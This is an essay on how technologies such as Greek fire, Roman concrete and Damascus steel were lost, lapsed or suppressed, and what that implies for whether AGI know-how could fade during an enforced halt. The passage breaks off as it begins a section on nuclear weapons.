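# Lost and suppressed technologies, and whether AI know-how could be forgotten

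## What it means to lose a technology

A lost technology is one that people could once make but nobody alive can make now. Few techniques have been lost this completely. Many more have lapsed, so that later engineers had to rebuild the skills and factories behind them. Governments and firms have kept others secret. These cases matter to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because people who doubt that anyone could stop its development often say that AI "cannot be uninvented".

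In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the saying its general form: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He was comparing invention of every kind, not just AI, to drawing balls from an urn. His reasons appear in a thought experiment about a weapon so destructive and easy to make that its use wrecks civilisation. He argues that survivors would remember the idea and pass it on, and that if they did forget it, physicists would rediscover it once they resumed research. The saying therefore depends on claims about both memory and rediscovery. Historical cases can test these claims and give some idea of how long the gap between forgetting and rediscovery can be.

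### Deep learning, AGI and a halt

Deep learning is the method behind current AI systems. Engineers set up a neural network, a program with many layers of simple calculations that depend on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. They feed it examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can write text, recognise images or produce computer code, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in this process. More of it has usually brought better results, so developers train the largest models in data centres full of specialised chips, which few firms can afford.

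Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which handles one task. Writers disagree about exactly which systems would qualify.

Some researchers and campaigners want an enforced halt to AGI development, either by law or by agreement between states. How much a halt could achieve depends partly on its restart time, which is how long developers would need to regain the capability they had when it began, once it ended or somebody broke it. They could resume where they had stopped if their know-how survived intact, but if it had faded they would first have to rebuild it, which would delay AGI beyond the halt itself.

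### Four stores of know-how

Know-how is the ability to make something work in practice, as distinct from knowing the theory behind it. Part of it is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy in forms such as papers, drawings, recipes and computer code. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture.

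A society keeps its know-how in four places. Records hold the explicit part. People hold the tacit part, along with whatever they never wrote down. Surviving objects hold some too, because a skilled person can take apart a machine or analyse a material and work back towards the method. The rest is in the production base, meaning the factories, tools, suppliers and materials that a product needs. Much of the know-how there goes unnoticed. For example, a machinist may never learn why a certain tool has its shape, and a firm may not know exactly what its supplier does to the cloth. A technique disappears only when all four stores fail and nobody reinvents it from scratch.

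In *Technically Lost* (2026), part of his criticalmaas series on the history of technology and the future of AI, Matthijs Maas describes what happened when engineers returned in 2013 to the F-1, the engine of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. They had all the original design documents but still had to rework the engine almost entirely. Its first builders had designed it by trial and error and did not fully understand some aspects of its behaviour themselves. They had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody documented, and many of the ordinary parts in the blueprints no longer exist. The later team scanned the outside of a surviving engine just to make tools that fitted its bolts. The documents and the surviving engine gave the team a starting point, but they did not replace the original builders and suppliers.

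Girolamo Segato, an Italian Egyptologist of the early nineteenth century, found a way to turn parts of corpses into something like stone while keeping their shape and some of their elasticity. The method was lost because he worked alone, destroyed his notes and died soon afterwards. Specimens survive in Florence, but nobody has worked out from them how he did it.

### Lost, lapsed and suppressed technologies

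Segato's petrification is a lost technology. A lapsed technology, such as the F-1 engine, is one whose principles people still know but which they can't make again without rebuilding the skills or production base. A suppressed technology is one that somebody knows but deliberately keeps secret or out of use, as a firm does with a recipe or a state with a weapon.

Techniques move between these conditions. The Byzantine state guarded the secret of Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, but the secret was eventually lost. The makers of Fogbank, a classified material for American warheads, had to re-engineer it after production lapsed. Secrecy can also lead to the loss of a commercial recipe. Maas relates that McDonald's changed the formula of its secret sauce in 1991, lost track of the original, and had to reconstruct it in 2004 with a supplier's help.

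A technology can be reinvented without having been lost, if the later inventors have not heard of the earlier invention. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is compiling a database of inventions, notes in the magazine Asterisk that the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and that Texas Instruments and General Electric reinvented it in 1962.

### The technological completion conjecture

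Bostrom's older argument about what humanity will eventually invent bears directly on what it could give up. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines technology as useful information that people can pass on through culture. A farmer's tractor is an artefact, and the technology is the information people need to produce tractors. Bostrom also proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical law and material constraints.

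Bostrom compares the basic capabilities that people could obtain to a box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. How people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the box fills. The box fills because neglected capabilities get easier to obtain as instruments and general understanding improve. Eventually even a tiny effort succeeds along a route that nobody had funded, or an indirect route opens.

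Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some physically possible capability is so difficult that no amount of effort ever achieves it, or if people could develop something but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. He also distinguishes having a capability from using it, and sets no date for developing it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarizes the idea more broadly than he does, covering all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow and omitting the words "important" and "basic". The broader wording implies that someone must eventually fill the gap left by every lost recipe, while Bostrom's implies this only for recipes that gave people an important ability for which they have no substitute.

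Lost technologies are therefore weak evidence against the conjecture's main claim. A loss could refute it only if the capability was important, people kept trying to regain it, and the loss was permanent, which no finite stretch of history can establish. The cases are much better evidence about the proviso, because they show what happens when effort does cease. Craftsmen die without pupils, a factory closes, or a state breaks up, and an ability is lost until somebody takes up the work again.

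The proviso concerns research as a whole, however, and a halt on AGI would stop only one line of it. Computing, mathematics and neuroscience would continue, and by Bostrom's reasoning their progress would keep reducing the effort AGI requires. A permanent stop would be harder. Bostrom considers whether humanity might stay at some technological plateau forever, and lists what giving up development would require. Enough people would have to turn against further development, and their decision would have to reach every country, leave no underground movement able to continue, and hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond.

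In the later paper, Bostrom calls a general renunciation of technology "exceedingly unpromising" and adds that permanent stagnation, if it could be achieved at all, would itself be a catastrophe. He is more favourable to slowing particular dangerous lines of research, because even a little extra time can help. Someone who wants a halt lasting decades can therefore accept the conjecture. They need to know how quickly people lose the know-how in a single line of research after work on it stops, and how quickly it can be recovered.

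### How often people lose technologies

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, has made the boldest case that no technology is ever completely lost. According to CogDogBlog's *Tech Extinction* (2011), he proposed in 2006 that species of technology, unlike biological species, do not go extinct. He repeated the claim in his book *What Technology Wants*, citing oxcarts in Burma, hand spinning in Bolivia and collectors of vinyl records. KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) reports that he then told the science correspondent Robert Krulwich on American public radio that he could find no tool or invention that had "disappeared completely from Earth".

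Krulwich expected to refute Kelly within half an hour. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Palaeolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 catalogue, and found that somebody still made every one, according to an account quoted in Kelly's *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*. He then asked his listeners for suggestions. Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) lists the three he thought were definitely dead, which were radium suppositories, the corvus (a plank for boarding enemy ships in Roman sea battles) and the memory device in a 1950s jukebox. Kelly had an answer to each.

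Kelly's success depends partly on the test. A technology passes if anybody makes an example of it now, including an enthusiast who builds a replica from a description, so an interruption of several centuries does not count against him. "Species" is also a broad category. The boarding plank survives as a kind of thing, whether or not the skills of the Roman crews who used it survived. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly grants that specific know-how may occasionally disappear, and gives Greek fire as his example.

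Fortier-Dubois took the opposite approach and went through almost every case that people commonly cite as a lost technology. Many are not true losses. Antonio Stradivari's violins reflect great skill and a famous name, and listeners in repeated tests have not been able to tell them from other fine instruments. The Roman glass that supposedly bent without breaking is almost certainly a legend. The Lycurgus cup, a Roman vessel that looks green when lit from the front and red when lit from behind, is real. Its makers' exact process is lost, but modern chemists can make glass with the same property. Fortier-Dubois considers the few true losses marginal. He reasons that people document techniques that matter or leave objects that others can study, so a loss lasts only when nobody cares enough to reverse it. He makes an exception for small, isolated societies.

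That explanation is hard to refute, because any technique still missing can count as one that nobody wanted badly enough. The history of scurvy fits it poorly. Maas notes that a cure based on vitamin C dates from 1747 and that the Royal Navy had adopted it by 1799. In 1860 the navy replaced lemon juice with an ineffective substitute, and the cure did not come back until the early 1900s. The navy had good reason to want the cure, but it had no correct theory of why lemon juice worked, so nobody could see that the substitute lacked the necessary ingredient.

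Maas's own survey is the most detailed of the three. He distinguishes five kinds of loss: all original examples of a technology, the awareness that it existed, the method for making it, the meaning or function of the objects that remain, and the ability to manufacture it. He notes that a technology can be lost in several of these ways at once, and then sets out a rough scale of how deeply it has been lost.

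| Grade | Maas's name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Memory mirage | A technology that never existed, such as Archimedes' solar heat ray |
| 0 | Memetically fragile | In use now, but with supply chains or tacit knowledge that a shock could easily shatter |
| 1 | Obsolete | Mostly superseded, though people still make, use and understand it |
| 2 | Senescent | Out of production, but trivial to start making again |
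| 3 | Withered | Understood in theory; the tacit knowledge has gone, and resuming production would take lengthy rebuilding |
| 4 | Prodigal | Lost, locally or everywhere, and later rediscovered, such as Mayan rubber |
| 5 | Obsolete enigma | Exact workings still unknown, but other methods now equal it, such as Greek fire |
| 6 | Exhausted resource | Hard to make because a basic material has run out |
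| 7 | Genuine loss | Nobody knows how to make it, such as Segato's petrification |
| 8 | "Dark matter" loss | Nobody remembers that it existed |

Maas's closing list of grade 7 technologies, those that are lost, unrecovered and arguably unequalled, has only one entry. It is the Electronium, an early machine that combined an electronic synthesiser with automatic composition. Segato's process also belongs on the list by Maas's own scale, but the list would still be very short.

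Many cases fall into the middle grades. Maas quotes the historian Beatrice Heuser, who argues that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot technical inventions, including the gear, and rediscovered them centuries later. Dhaka muslin, a very fine cotton cloth from Bengal, became feasible to make again only in the last decade or so, after the rediscovery of the rare cotton plant it needs. When Polaroid stopped production in 2008, the precise chemistry of its instant film was lost, and a group called the Impossible Project had to engineer a new version. Maas classifies the modern cases as "prodigal", together with ancient techniques that had vanished completely. The F-1 engine fits better as a lapse, because its blueprints remained on file throughout. Sorting the modern cases that way strengthens his main finding that true losses are few and lapses are many.

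He also finds that modern technologies tend to be lost temporarily when they are secret, when their designers worked by trial without a full theory, when they depend on tacit knowledge or on custom-made parts no longer in production, and when people abandon them for some time. He compiled the survey alone, largely from other people's accounts, and marks several of his classifications as arguable, so the grade of a given case is open to dispute. The broader finding that true losses are rare is better supported, since Fortier-Dubois, who set out to explain away the famous examples, also found few.

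### Losses that left no trace

Counts of lost technologies include only losses that somebody noticed, so nobody knows how many other technologies have been forgotten entirely. Maas puts question marks beside his last grade, for technologies that nobody remembers, but he reports a case that belonged there until recently. Between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, the Middle East had a technically sophisticated printing industry that used cast tin plates, and scholars have only lately rediscovered that it existed.

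Whether an object survives depends heavily on its material. In *No True Scotland*, Maas calls this the "wooden stupa effect", a phrase borrowed from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century CE, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were, by Breen's figures, 400 to 700 feet tall, far higher than almost anything in Rome at the time. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire and they burned down completely, while Rome's stone buildings still stand. Breen concludes that the historical record is only the fire-resistant part of something much larger.

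This bias makes it impossible to turn the surveys into a rate of loss. Fortier-Dubois drew the more than 1,550 technologies in his database mainly from Wikipedia, and he dates early inventions by the oldest evidence found, which can be thin. The first sign of the hourglass, for instance, is an Italian painting of 1338, although blown glass is some 2,000 years old. Inventions that vanished without a trace are missing from both the handful of known losses and the total, so dividing one by the other gives too low a fraction. Krulwich's challenge to Kelly had the same weakness, since his listeners could nominate only devices they had heard of.

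The famous cases are also a skewed sample because people retell them for their strangeness. Lists of lost inventions favour lone geniuses, state secrets and single baffling objects, and some of the entries never existed. They seldom include a change in naval rations or a discontinued film, although such cases are better documented. Documentation introduces another bias, because large modern organisations keep files that prove what they could once do, while most ancient workshops left none. A long list of modern lapses therefore does not show that modern techniques are more fragile than old ones.

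A halt on AGI would more closely resemble the undramatic lapses. Like the builders of the F-1 rocket engine, developers would abandon a technique whose theory remained in print and whose products other people had already seen working.

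## How Greek fire, Roman concrete and Damascus steel were lost

Greek fire, Roman concrete and Damascus steel are standard examples of lost technologies, but each was lost in a different way. The Byzantine state let only a small number of people know how to make Greek fire. Builders across the Roman Empire knew how to make concrete, but demand for it collapsed. Damascus steel may have been lost because the ore changed, even though its makers kept following the right steps.

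### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships through a metal tube on the bow. The Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman Empire and outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates the weapon's use at sea from about 673 to at least the 1180s. It helped the Byzantines break two Arab sieges of their capital, Constantinople, and later emperors used it against rebels and raiders.

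The Byzantines called their weapon "sea fire" or "liquid fire". "Greek fire" was the Crusaders' name, and western chroniclers used it for almost any incendiary weapon, so their reports are weak evidence of whether the secret got out. When the French knight Jean de Joinville described Muslim armies using Greek fire against Crusaders in the thirteenth century, he may have seen a quite different weapon.

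The historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls Greek fire "the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world". His 1992 article, reprinted in a later collection as *Secrecy, technology, and war* (2017), explains how the secrecy worked. It describes the weapon as a system that included the liquid, the equipment that prepared and sprayed it, ships built to carry it, and specially trained crews. The Byzantines divided knowledge of the system so that each operator or technician understood only his own part, and an enemy who captured one of them could not learn the rest from him. Modern weapons programmes divide knowledge for the same reason.

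Two rivals captured Byzantine equipment for spraying Greek fire without gaining the ability to spray it themselves. In 814 the Bulgarians took two Byzantine towns and found 36 of the spraying tubes and a quantity of the liquid, but could use neither. In 827 the Arabs captured a fire-carrying ship intact. They had their own incendiaries, which they threw by hand or with catapults, but they never copied the Byzantine method of spraying fire from a ship.

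Roland's explanation fits these failures, though others are possible. The Bulgarians fought mainly on land and may not have had much use for a naval weapon. The surviving accounts are largely Byzantine and do not record how hard anyone tried.

#### Legend and source

Much of what people repeat about the secret of Greek fire comes from Byzantine stories. In a manual of government, the emperor Constantine VII (reigned 913–959) told his son never to reveal the fire to foreigners. He claimed that an angel had shown it to Constantine the Great and ordered that only Christians should make it, and only in the capital. Constantine the Great died more than three centuries before the weapon first appears in the sources, so the story is no use as evidence of its origin, but it is good evidence of a policy of keeping manufacture in one city.

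The manual also describes an official who took a bribe to hand some of the fire to foreigners and was consumed by flames from heaven as he entered a church. Even without the miracle, the passage suggests that the palace knew of a leak, or at least feared one.

Greek fire is usually credited to Kallinikos, an architect who fled to Constantinople from Heliopolis in Syria. His name comes from Theophanes the Confessor, a monk who wrote in the early ninth century, well over a hundred years later. Theophanes also mentions Byzantine ships with spraying tubes in 671–672, before Kallinikos appears in his account. Charles suggests that Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon. Roland leaves open who Kallinikos was, how he got the formula and why he took it to the Byzantines. The eleventh-century chronicler George Kedrenos claimed that descendants of Kallinikos still kept the secret in his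 own day, but modern scholars find this implausible.

Historians have also disagreed about what kind of weapon Greek fire was. In *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, John Haldon (2006) writes that they now widely agree that it used petroleum and had no connection with explosives, although several earlier writers had proposed one. He was replying in part to Theodoros Korres, who accepted the petroleum but argued that Greek fire was a projectile thrown by a catapult. No recipe, device or sample survives that could settle such questions, so historians work from military manuals, chronicles and pictures, whose makers had rarely handled the weapon and in some cases had orders not to describe it.

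#### Why it disappeared

The Byzantine princess Anna Komnene described Greek fire being used against a fleet from Pisa in 1099 and against the Normans on land in 1108. Reports then become scarce. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203, the defenders sent improvised fireships against its fleet, but no account confirms that they used Greek fire. Clear evidence of the weapon ends more than two centuries before 1453, so nobody can confirm Charles's claim that the recipe died with the empire that year.

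There are three explanations usually given for the loss of Greek fire. The Byzantines may have lost the knowledge of its composition or, as Charles suggests, of how to propel the liquid. They may have lost their supply of crude oil. Haldon points out that the main sources listed in Constantine VII's manual lay north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus, and the empire later lost access to those regions. Or they may have lost the navy that carried the weapon, since the empire had largely disarmed in the two decades before the Crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204.

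The list of oil sources shows which supplies the weapon depended on, but no text gives a date when they stopped. The improvised fireships of 1203 show that the navy was in poor condition, though it might still have sprayed fire from the few ships it had. The idea that the secret was forgotten rests mostly on a lack of written mentions, which we would also see if the Byzantines still knew the method but lacked oil or ships.

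The explanations can also be true together. If Roland is right about the division of knowledge, the weapon was vulnerable to the loss of any one part. Crews without fuel could not train recruits, and technicians without ships had nobody to supply. Secrecy would have made a shortage more dangerous, because nobody outside the system could replace the missing part, whereas allies who had been taught the method might have been able to teach it back. Any such account is an inference, since no Byzantine writer describes how the weapon went out of use.

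The capability survived the loss of the Byzantine version, and modern armies have long had weapons with the same effect. Chinese soldiers were using a petroleum flamethrower by 919, while the Byzantines still knew how to make theirs, and it is unclear whether Byzantine technology influenced the Chinese weapon. In 2002 Haldon led an attempt to reconstruct the Byzantine weapon with crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian. A reconstruction can show that a proposed method is workable, but without an original sample it can't show that the Byzantines used it.

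### Roman concrete

By contrast, nobody tried to keep Roman concrete secret. Builders burned limestone to make quicklime and combined it with water, broken rock and volcanic ash. The ash, called pozzolana after the town of Pozzuoli near Naples, reacts with lime to form a binder that hardens even under water. According to *Investigations into Roman Mortar from Sucidava, Romania*, Roman builders began with simple lime mortar in the second century BCE, added the ash over the next hundred years or so, and their technique peaked between the first and third centuries CE.

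The know-how for Roman concrete was spread across a whole building industry and several written works, so the loss of any one workshop, family or mine could not have ended it. The architect Vitruvius gave proportions and materials in his *Ten Books on Architecture* in the first century BCE, and the encyclopaedist Pliny the Elder wrote about the same materials a century later. *Discovery of a Roman Quarry for Pozzolanic aggregates in the Euganean Hills* explains that both writers distinguished the volcanic material of the hills near Rome from the ash around the Gulf of Pozzuoli. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* describes how Roman engineers who had no ash used crushed clay bricks instead, which made a lower-quality mortar.

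Roman concrete declined as the system that used it in very large quantities broke down. A vault or a harbour wall needed quarries, kilns, fuel, timber moulds, transport and much organised labour, and a state or a rich patron to pay for them. In the western provinces, demand for such structures shrank with the empire. The decline was gradual. Lime mortar never fell out of use, and *Sustainable Mortars* describes the high-strength Roman kind as lasting until the Middle Ages. Medieval masons built in stone and brick, with mortar in the joints, and had little reason to pour large masses of concrete.

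Medieval scribes copied Vitruvius's text, and printers in Italy issued it in the 1480s, but its publication did not bring back large-scale concrete. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton tested mortars for a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks and chose a mixture that included volcanic ash from Italy. In 1824 Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement, the ancestor of the cement in most modern concrete. By the end of the nineteenth century builders were pouring concrete around steel bars, which the Romans never did. The West therefore went well over a thousand years between Roman practice and its replacement, even though a description was available throughout.

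#### What the lime lumps revealed

Roman concrete often contains small white lumps of lime, called lime clasts. Masic, Seymour and Maragh (2023) argued in *Hot mixing* that the lumps came from the builders' method rather than from the careless mixing that many researchers had blamed. In hot mixing, builders add quicklime directly to the mixture, where its reaction with water gives off heat and leaves lumps behind. In the usual account, Roman builders first slaked the quicklime by adding water, then mixed the resulting paste with ash.

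The team mapped the chemistry and microscopic structure of the lumps in old mortar, including samples from the city wall of Privernum, an ancient town south-east of Rome. *Hot mixing* concludes that the Romans used quicklime, either with slaked lime or instead of it. It also proposes that the lumps act as a reserve of calcium, so that when a crack lets water in, some of the lime dissolves and new mineral grows in the crack and closes it.

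Science News Explores' *Chemists have unlocked the secrets of long-lasting Roman concrete* describes how the researchers then tested the idea on new concrete. They made blocks with and without hot mixing, broke each in half, set the halves a small distance apart and let water trickle through the gap. The hot-mixed blocks sealed themselves within two to three weeks, and the others never did. The American Ceramic Society's *Relict no more* reports that calcite, a common form of calcium carbonate, had filled the cracks, and that the team was working to sell a concrete based on the findings.

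That experiment shows that a mixture with lime lumps can heal a crack within weeks. It does not show that ancient walls lasted for this reason, or that Roman builders chose hot mixing to get the effect. They could have preferred it because it saved a step. The commercial plan is another reason to look for evidence from outside the laboratory, and some came from an excavation.

#### The building site at Pompeii

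When Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE, it buried a half-finished building site at Pompeii. In *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology*, Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues (2025) compared material from the site's finished walls, walls still under construction, and piles of dry raw material. They found that the workers had mixed quicklime with dry volcanic ash before adding water. According to Nature Asia (2025), the walls also had a chemical signature and a pattern of cracks and pores that hot mixing would explain.

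The piles are better evidence than a finished wall, because the builders stopped partway through and left the steps visible, whereas researchers have to infer the steps from a wall. Admir Masic is an author of both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check of the first, although its team also included archaeologists from the Pompeii site.

The finding seemed to contradict Vitruvius. In MIT's *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*, Masic says he respected Vitruvius and so found it difficult to suggest that his description might be inaccurate. He later said, in Archaeology's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed*, that building methods could have changed in the hundred years between the book and the eruption. The Conversation's *A 2,000-year-old building site reveals the raw ingredients for ancient Roman concrete* (2025), by the ancient historian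 Ray Laurence, adds that Vitruvius did recommend mixing ash with lime, and that later readers merely assumed he did not mean hot mixing. Pliny clearly describes how quicklime reacts with water. Whichever explanation is correct, people had Vitruvius's text for centuries without learning hot mixing from it.

Laurence also cautions that it is hard to tell how widespread the method was, and a later study supports this. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined second-century concrete from beneath a latrine at Hadrian's Villa in Tivoli. They found lime lumps that looked like those in the 2023 study, but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They thought it safer to attribute the lumps to incompletely burned limestone, lime that had only partly reacted with water, and a slow later reaction with carbon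 dioxide. That reaction had turned every lump into calcite, so they could no longer tell whether a given lump had gone in as quicklime or slaked lime.

The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues studied a single sample from one building and found that it does not prove hot mixing, but they did not show that its builders avoided it. The Pompeii study is strong evidence about one site on one day in 79 CE. Roman builders worked for several centuries across a large empire and used a different mixture, of ash and seawater, for harbours, so there was probably no single Roman method to recover.

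#### Whether modern concrete had already matched it

Ordinary modern concrete is stronger under load than Roman concrete and gains its strength much faster. The popular claim that the Romans made better concrete than people make today is really about durability, and the surviving buildings are a biased sample for judging that, because badly made Roman structures fell down long ago.

Steel complicates the comparison further. In July 2026 Scientific American quoted the concrete specialist Maria Juenger, who called steel "the elephant in the room". Most modern concrete contains steel bars, which let it carry forces that would crack a Roman beam. The bars can also rust, and Zhu and colleagues name this corrosion as the main threat to the durability of modern structures. Roman concrete had no bars, and Zhu and colleagues write that its long survival does not imply it is more durable than modern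 concrete in all conditions. They add that the slow reaction they observed took centuries to millennia, far longer than the working life of a modern bridge.

By the nineteenth century, builders had thus equalled Roman concrete for most purposes without knowing about hot mixing. Its ability to repair itself may still be worth having. Masic told MIT News that his group wants only to "translate a few sentences from this book of knowledge" into modern practice, and he does not propose going back to the old material.

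The ingredients of Roman concrete, buildings made with it and a written account of the technique all survived, so "lost" describes it poorly. Large-scale concrete construction lapsed in the West, but people did lose one detail, the use of quicklime in the dry mix, which the builders at Pompeii knew and later readers did not find in Vitruvius. Nobody noticed it was missing, because it had no effect on anything they were trying to build. Researchers needed electron microscopes and a buried building site to recover it, long after the main technique had a successor.

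### Damascus steel

People lost the ability to make Damascus steel even though nothing needed to make it seemed to be missing. Europeans gave the name to swords from the Middle East with a flowing pattern on the blade, like ripples on water. Smiths forged them from small cakes of high-carbon steel called wootz, which came mostly from southern India. Many modern knives sold as "Damascus" also have a pattern, but their makers use a different technique, welding together layers of different steels.

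Two groups of craftsmen, often thousands of kilometres apart, each held part of the know-how. Steelmakers made the cakes of steel in closed clay pots, and smiths in Persia, Syria and elsewhere bought them and forged the blades. Neither group had a theory of what it was doing. Roland notes that artisans made high-quality steel long before crystallography revealed its composition in the 1920s, and that they passed on their techniques through apprenticeship. A smith could teach his apprentice what to do and what to look for, but not what the steel contained.

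Experts disagree about when production of Damascus blades stopped. Some think the finest blades were last made in the mid-eighteenth century, while a group that met in New York in 1985 agreed only that the art had disappeared by the mid-nineteenth century or earlier. People continued to make wootz steel for longer, and the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy described a demonstration of the process in Sri Lanka in the early 1900s.

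Europeans started trying to copy the steel while some people in Asia could still make it. The chemist Michael Faraday analysed wootz in 1819 and wrongly attributed its qualities to aluminium and silica. Smiths working for Jean-Robert Bréant in Paris in the 1820s failed to forge cakes of genuine wootz. Pavel Anosov, who ran a steelworks in the Urals, announced in 1841 that he had reproduced the patterned steel, but his success did not lead to a lasting revival. Like the Bulgarians with their captured tubes, these investigators had original objects and material.

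#### The trace elements

The best-known modern reproduction of Damascus steel came from John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, and Alfred Pendray, a bladesmith from Florida. They began working together in the 1980s and needed about ten years. They required a blade to match old ones in both surface pattern and internal structure, in which tiny hard particles of iron carbide lie in bands. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) reports chemical analyses of a small number of genuine old blades, including swords that a Swiss researcher had studied in 1924, and compares them with blades that Pendray had forged.

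The pattern turned out to depend on small amounts of certain metals, above all vanadium. These impurities settle in layers as the steel solidifies, and carbide particles later gather along the layers. Steel without the impurities does not form the bands under the same treatment. *Damascus Steel Revisited* (2018), by Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, gives the effective level of vanadium as low as 0.004 per cent by weight, or 40 parts per million. It also reports that they discovered vanadium's role only near the end of the project. Two experts with a modern laboratory had therefore worked for years by trial, as the old smiths did, without knowing which property of their material was decisive.

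The 1998 paper uses this result to explain the loss. Good and bad cakes of wootz look alike, so a smith could not have known that the impurities mattered. For generations, the cakes may have come from an ore that happened to contain them. If that ore then ran out, or trade routes shifted, smiths following the same steps would have got plain blades. They would have had no reason to teach apprentices a method that had stopped working, so by the time suitable ore turned up again, nobody would still have known the method.

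This differs from forgetting, because the smiths would still have had all their skill when the steel was lost. The Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy in much the same way when it changed the juice it gave sailors. With the steel, though, the change would have come from the supplier, and the smiths may not have known about it.

#### What remains in dispute

The laboratory evidence is strong, because Pendray could make matching blades repeatedly and controlled comparisons showed the effect of the impurities. The historical evidence is much weaker. The analyses covered only a handful of swords, and nobody has identified the ore that supposedly ran out. According to the 1998 paper, testing the theory would require trace-element data from the Indian ore deposits that supplied the steelmakers.

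In the same period, firearms also reduced the value of a fine sword, Indian and Persian courts lost the wealth that had paid for such swords, and cheap European steel undercut the wootz makers. Any of these could have ended production with no change in the ore. They would also explain why smiths did not look for a new source of ore, as they presumably would have if the trade had been prosperous. Wootz makers kept working after the best blades had gone, as expected under the ore theory, but a fall in demand for luxury swords would have had the same result.

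Alipour, Rehren and Martinón-Torres (2020), in *Chromium crucible steel was first made in Persia*, showed that medieval steelmakers at Chahak, in southern Iran, deliberately added a mineral containing chromium. The steelmakers could not have known about chromium as an element, but they knew that the mineral improved their steel. Although their tradition was separate from the Indian one, it shows that some craftsmen could recognise an important additive by its results and write it into a recipe. An undetected change of ore is therefore less likely wherever such craftsmen supplied the smiths.

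Metallurgists also disagree about what counts as reproducing the steel. In *On the Bulat: Damascus Steels Revisited* (1980), Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby presented their own patterned high-carbon steels and attributed the pattern to the way the steel was worked. Verhoeven objected that their steel did not have the same internal structure as the old blades. In 2006 a German group led by Marianne Reibold and Peter Paufler reported carbon nanotubes, extremely fine tubes of carbon atoms, in a seventeenth-century sabre. Verhoeven doubted the identification, and the finding rested on a single sword. Even if the finding is correct, the smiths could not have seen the nanotubes or deliberately tried to make them.

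The loss of Damascus steel stopped mattering in practice long before these arguments began. Nineteenth-century industry produced good steel in quantities no wootz maker could approach, and modern tool steels cut at least as well as the old blades. The reconstruction recovered the pattern and provided an explanation of it that the original smiths never had.

### What each kind of loss requires

A technique can be lost because few people know it, demand lapses or an input disappears, but each of these causes is enough only under fairly demanding conditions. A small group's know-how disappears with the group only if outsiders have neither a full record nor enough understanding to work out the rest, and if training is interrupted for so long that the holders die or disperse. Byzantine policy deliberately kept outsiders from knowing enough to reproduce Greek fire, but a long interruption in training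 required a crisis, such as the loss of oil supplies or ships.

Techniques are lost more slowly when demand lapses, but even one that thousands of people know can disappear this way. For that to happen, demand has to be absent for longer than a working lifetime, and the skill must not survive in a related trade. Roman lime-burning and masonry survived, which is partly why concrete lapsed rather than disappearing completely, and why later builders could start from mortar.

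Losing a material does little harm when people know why they need it, because they can look for the same property elsewhere. Roman engineers short of volcanic ash used crushed brick. The loss is destructive when the makers cannot detect the property that matters, as with vanadium in Damascus steel, and no substitute happens to share it. The ore theory of Damascus steel is the least certain of the three explanations, but laboratory work has at least shown that a loss of this kind could happen.

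A halt on AGI would directly stop people from practicing AGI development, but the know-how would be lost in one of the other ways only if few people had it or it depended on an irreplaceable input.

| Mechanism | Case | Condition it requires | How people regained the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Greek fire | No complete record outside the group, and an interruption long enough to break the chain of training | By other methods; the original remains unknown |
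| Lapsed demand and practice | Roman concrete | No buyers for longer than a working lifetime, and no related trade that keeps the whole skill in use | New cements in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries; one Roman step came to light in 2023–2025 |
| Vanished input | Damascus steel (probable, not proven) | Makers do not know which property of the material matters, and available substitutes lack it | Industrial steel for most uses; laboratory reproduction of the pattern in the 1990s |

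## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Greek fire and Damascus steel were lost unintentionally. Nuclear weapons are the main modern case in which people have asked whether a society could lose a technology on purpose, and most experts have said it could not. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) quotes a group of prominent American defence scholars who wrote that the discovery of these weapons "lies behind us on the trajectory of history: it cannot be undone".

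Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleague Graham Spinardi disagreed. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The United States has been a partial test of this idea since 1992, when it stopped exploding nuclear weapons but kept its arsenal.

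### The argument

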